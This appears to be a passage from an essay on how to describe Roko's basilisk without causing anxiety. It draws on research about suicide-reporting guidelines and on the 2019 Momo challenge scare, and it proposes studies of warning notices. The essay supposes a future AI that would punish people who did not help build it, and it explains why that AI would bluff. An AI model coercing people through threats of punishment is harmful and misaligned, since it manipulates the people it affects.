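Many countries have guidelines for journalists based on this research. International guidelines from 2023 recommend giving accurate facts, saying where people can get help and reporting how others have coped. They advise against sensational headlines, repeated or prominent stories, and details of how someone died. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries that compared coverage or deaths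 before and after the release of guidelines. Afterwards, reports were 56% more likely to include accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, 33% more likely to leave out how the person died, and 16% more likely to avoid blaming a single cause, but headlines hardly changed.

It is less clear whether the guidelines save lives. Only three studies counted deaths, and their combined result was a 3% fall, with a likely range from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Deaths fell most in Austria, especially in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues, who carried out several of the 15 studies themselves, acknowledge that other changes over the same years could account for some of the results.

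### How far the comparison goes

Suicide kills people, and officials count the deaths, whereas the harm reported from the basilisk is worry, which ended within a minute for most people in the 2016 survey. Treating an article about the basilisk as if it were as dangerous as a careless report of a suicide would exaggerate the danger and might frighten readers.

Suicide reports and the basilisk argument also cause harm in different ways. A suicide report describes an act that a reader can copy, and deaths by the reported method rise more than deaths by other methods, which suggests that the detail matters. The basilisk argument describes what a machine might do, so a reader has no act to copy. People in a suicidal crisis were usually in difficulty before they read the news, but anyone who fears Roko's AI must have heard of the idea from someone. Silence could therefore, in principle, prevent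 that fear altogether. It can't do the same for suicide, because people encounter suicide in their own lives whatever newspapers print. They also need accurate information about it.

Accounts of the basilisk seem to resemble coverage of suicide in two ways. Most of the audience is unharmed but a small minority may be badly affected, so a writer who judges by the average reader will miss the problem. Readers may also learn from a story how people respond to such a thing. Many accounts of the basilisk say that it gave clever people nightmares, and a nervous reader could take that as a sign of what is about to happen to them. The nearest equivalent of a Papageno story would be an account of somebody who worried about the basilisk for an evening, heard why the AI would do better to bluff, and lost interest. This is a guess, since no one has tested either kind of account.

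### The Momo challenge

In February 2019, parents in Britain began warning each other about the "Momo challenge". Someone was supposedly using a picture of a woman with bulging eyes and long black hair to contact children online and tell them to hurt themselves. The picture showed a sculpture by a Japanese special-effects company that was not involved. Schools and police passed the warning on, and newspapers reported that they had.

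The Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, knew of no verified case in which the challenge had led anyone to harm themselves, and YouTube said it had seen no recent videos promoting it. The children's charity NSPCC said it had received more calls about the challenge from journalists than from worried parents. The charities were concerned that the publicity could put vulnerable people at risk, although the challenge itself apparently had not done so.

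Research on suicide coverage deals with a real danger that careless reports make worse, whereas nearly all of the danger from Momo came from the warnings themselves. People who passed on a warning meant to protect somebody, and probably thought a false alarm would do no harm. But the warnings had to describe Momo, so they spread the frightening picture or story to more families.

Warnings about the basilisk have the same problem. Many people have heard of the idea only because somebody called it dangerous. Both stories also became news because of how people reacted to them.

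Unlike Momo, the basilisk isn't a hoax, since Roko really made the argument and a few people report having worried about it for months. Momo was also easier to check, because a charity or a video site could look for the supposed victims and videos and report finding none. Nobody can look for a future AI, so a correction has to explain why the AI would have no reason to punish people, and that takes longer to read than the threat. The people who passed on the Momo story were mostly adults who feared for children, whereas anyone who reads a warning about the basilisk is supposedly in danger themselves.

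### Describing the argument to someone

A teacher, an encyclopedia editor or a friend answering a question may have to describe the basilisk. The evidence gives them little reason to open with a vague warning, which would probably make some people more anxious and turn few away. A notice that describes what follows leaves less to be curious about. It might read: "This page explains a claim that a future AI would punish people who didn't help to build it, and why most people who know the argument reject that conclusion." A reader who stops there has still learned that there are good objections.

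The title matters too, because many people see nothing else. "The idea you'll regret reading" makes people curious and leads them to expect harm, and a title like "Roko's basilisk and the objections to it" avoids both effects. The main objection belongs directly after the threat, because some people stop reading halfway. The writer doesn't need to describe the torture or tell readers that they are now targets. A writer who covers the history can mention the nightmares and also how quickly most people's worry passed. One sentence can suggest that readers who can't let the idea go talk to a therapist instead of looking for another rebuttal, much as a report about suicide includes a helpline number.

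If someone has never heard of the basilisk and hasn't asked about it, the simplest course is still not to mention it, and nobody will notice the omission.

Most of this advice comes from research on other subjects, but a website that already explains the basilisk could test it. People who arrived by searching for the name would be randomly shown no warning, a vague warning or a specific notice, all leading to the same explanation. The researchers would count how many people left on seeing the warning or notice, then ask the rest, straight away and again a week later, how worried they were. The study would only show the argument to people who were already about to read it.

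In the 2016 survey, about 6% of respondents had worried for a day or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 3%, researchers would need about 750 people in each group. Worry lasting a month or more matters most, but it affected only a little under 1% of respondents. To detect a halving of that rate, researchers would need more than 5,000 people in each group and a much longer follow-up. Some of the most worried people might also avoid the later questionnaire because it would remind them of the basilisk.

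Silence would be harder to test. Moderators could randomly choose whether to quietly remove each new post about the basilisk and write to its author, or leave it up with a link to an explanation. They could then count the posts and questions that followed. But LessWrong's moderator reported only about one frightened newcomer a month, and at that rate it would take more than eight years to collect a hundred cases.
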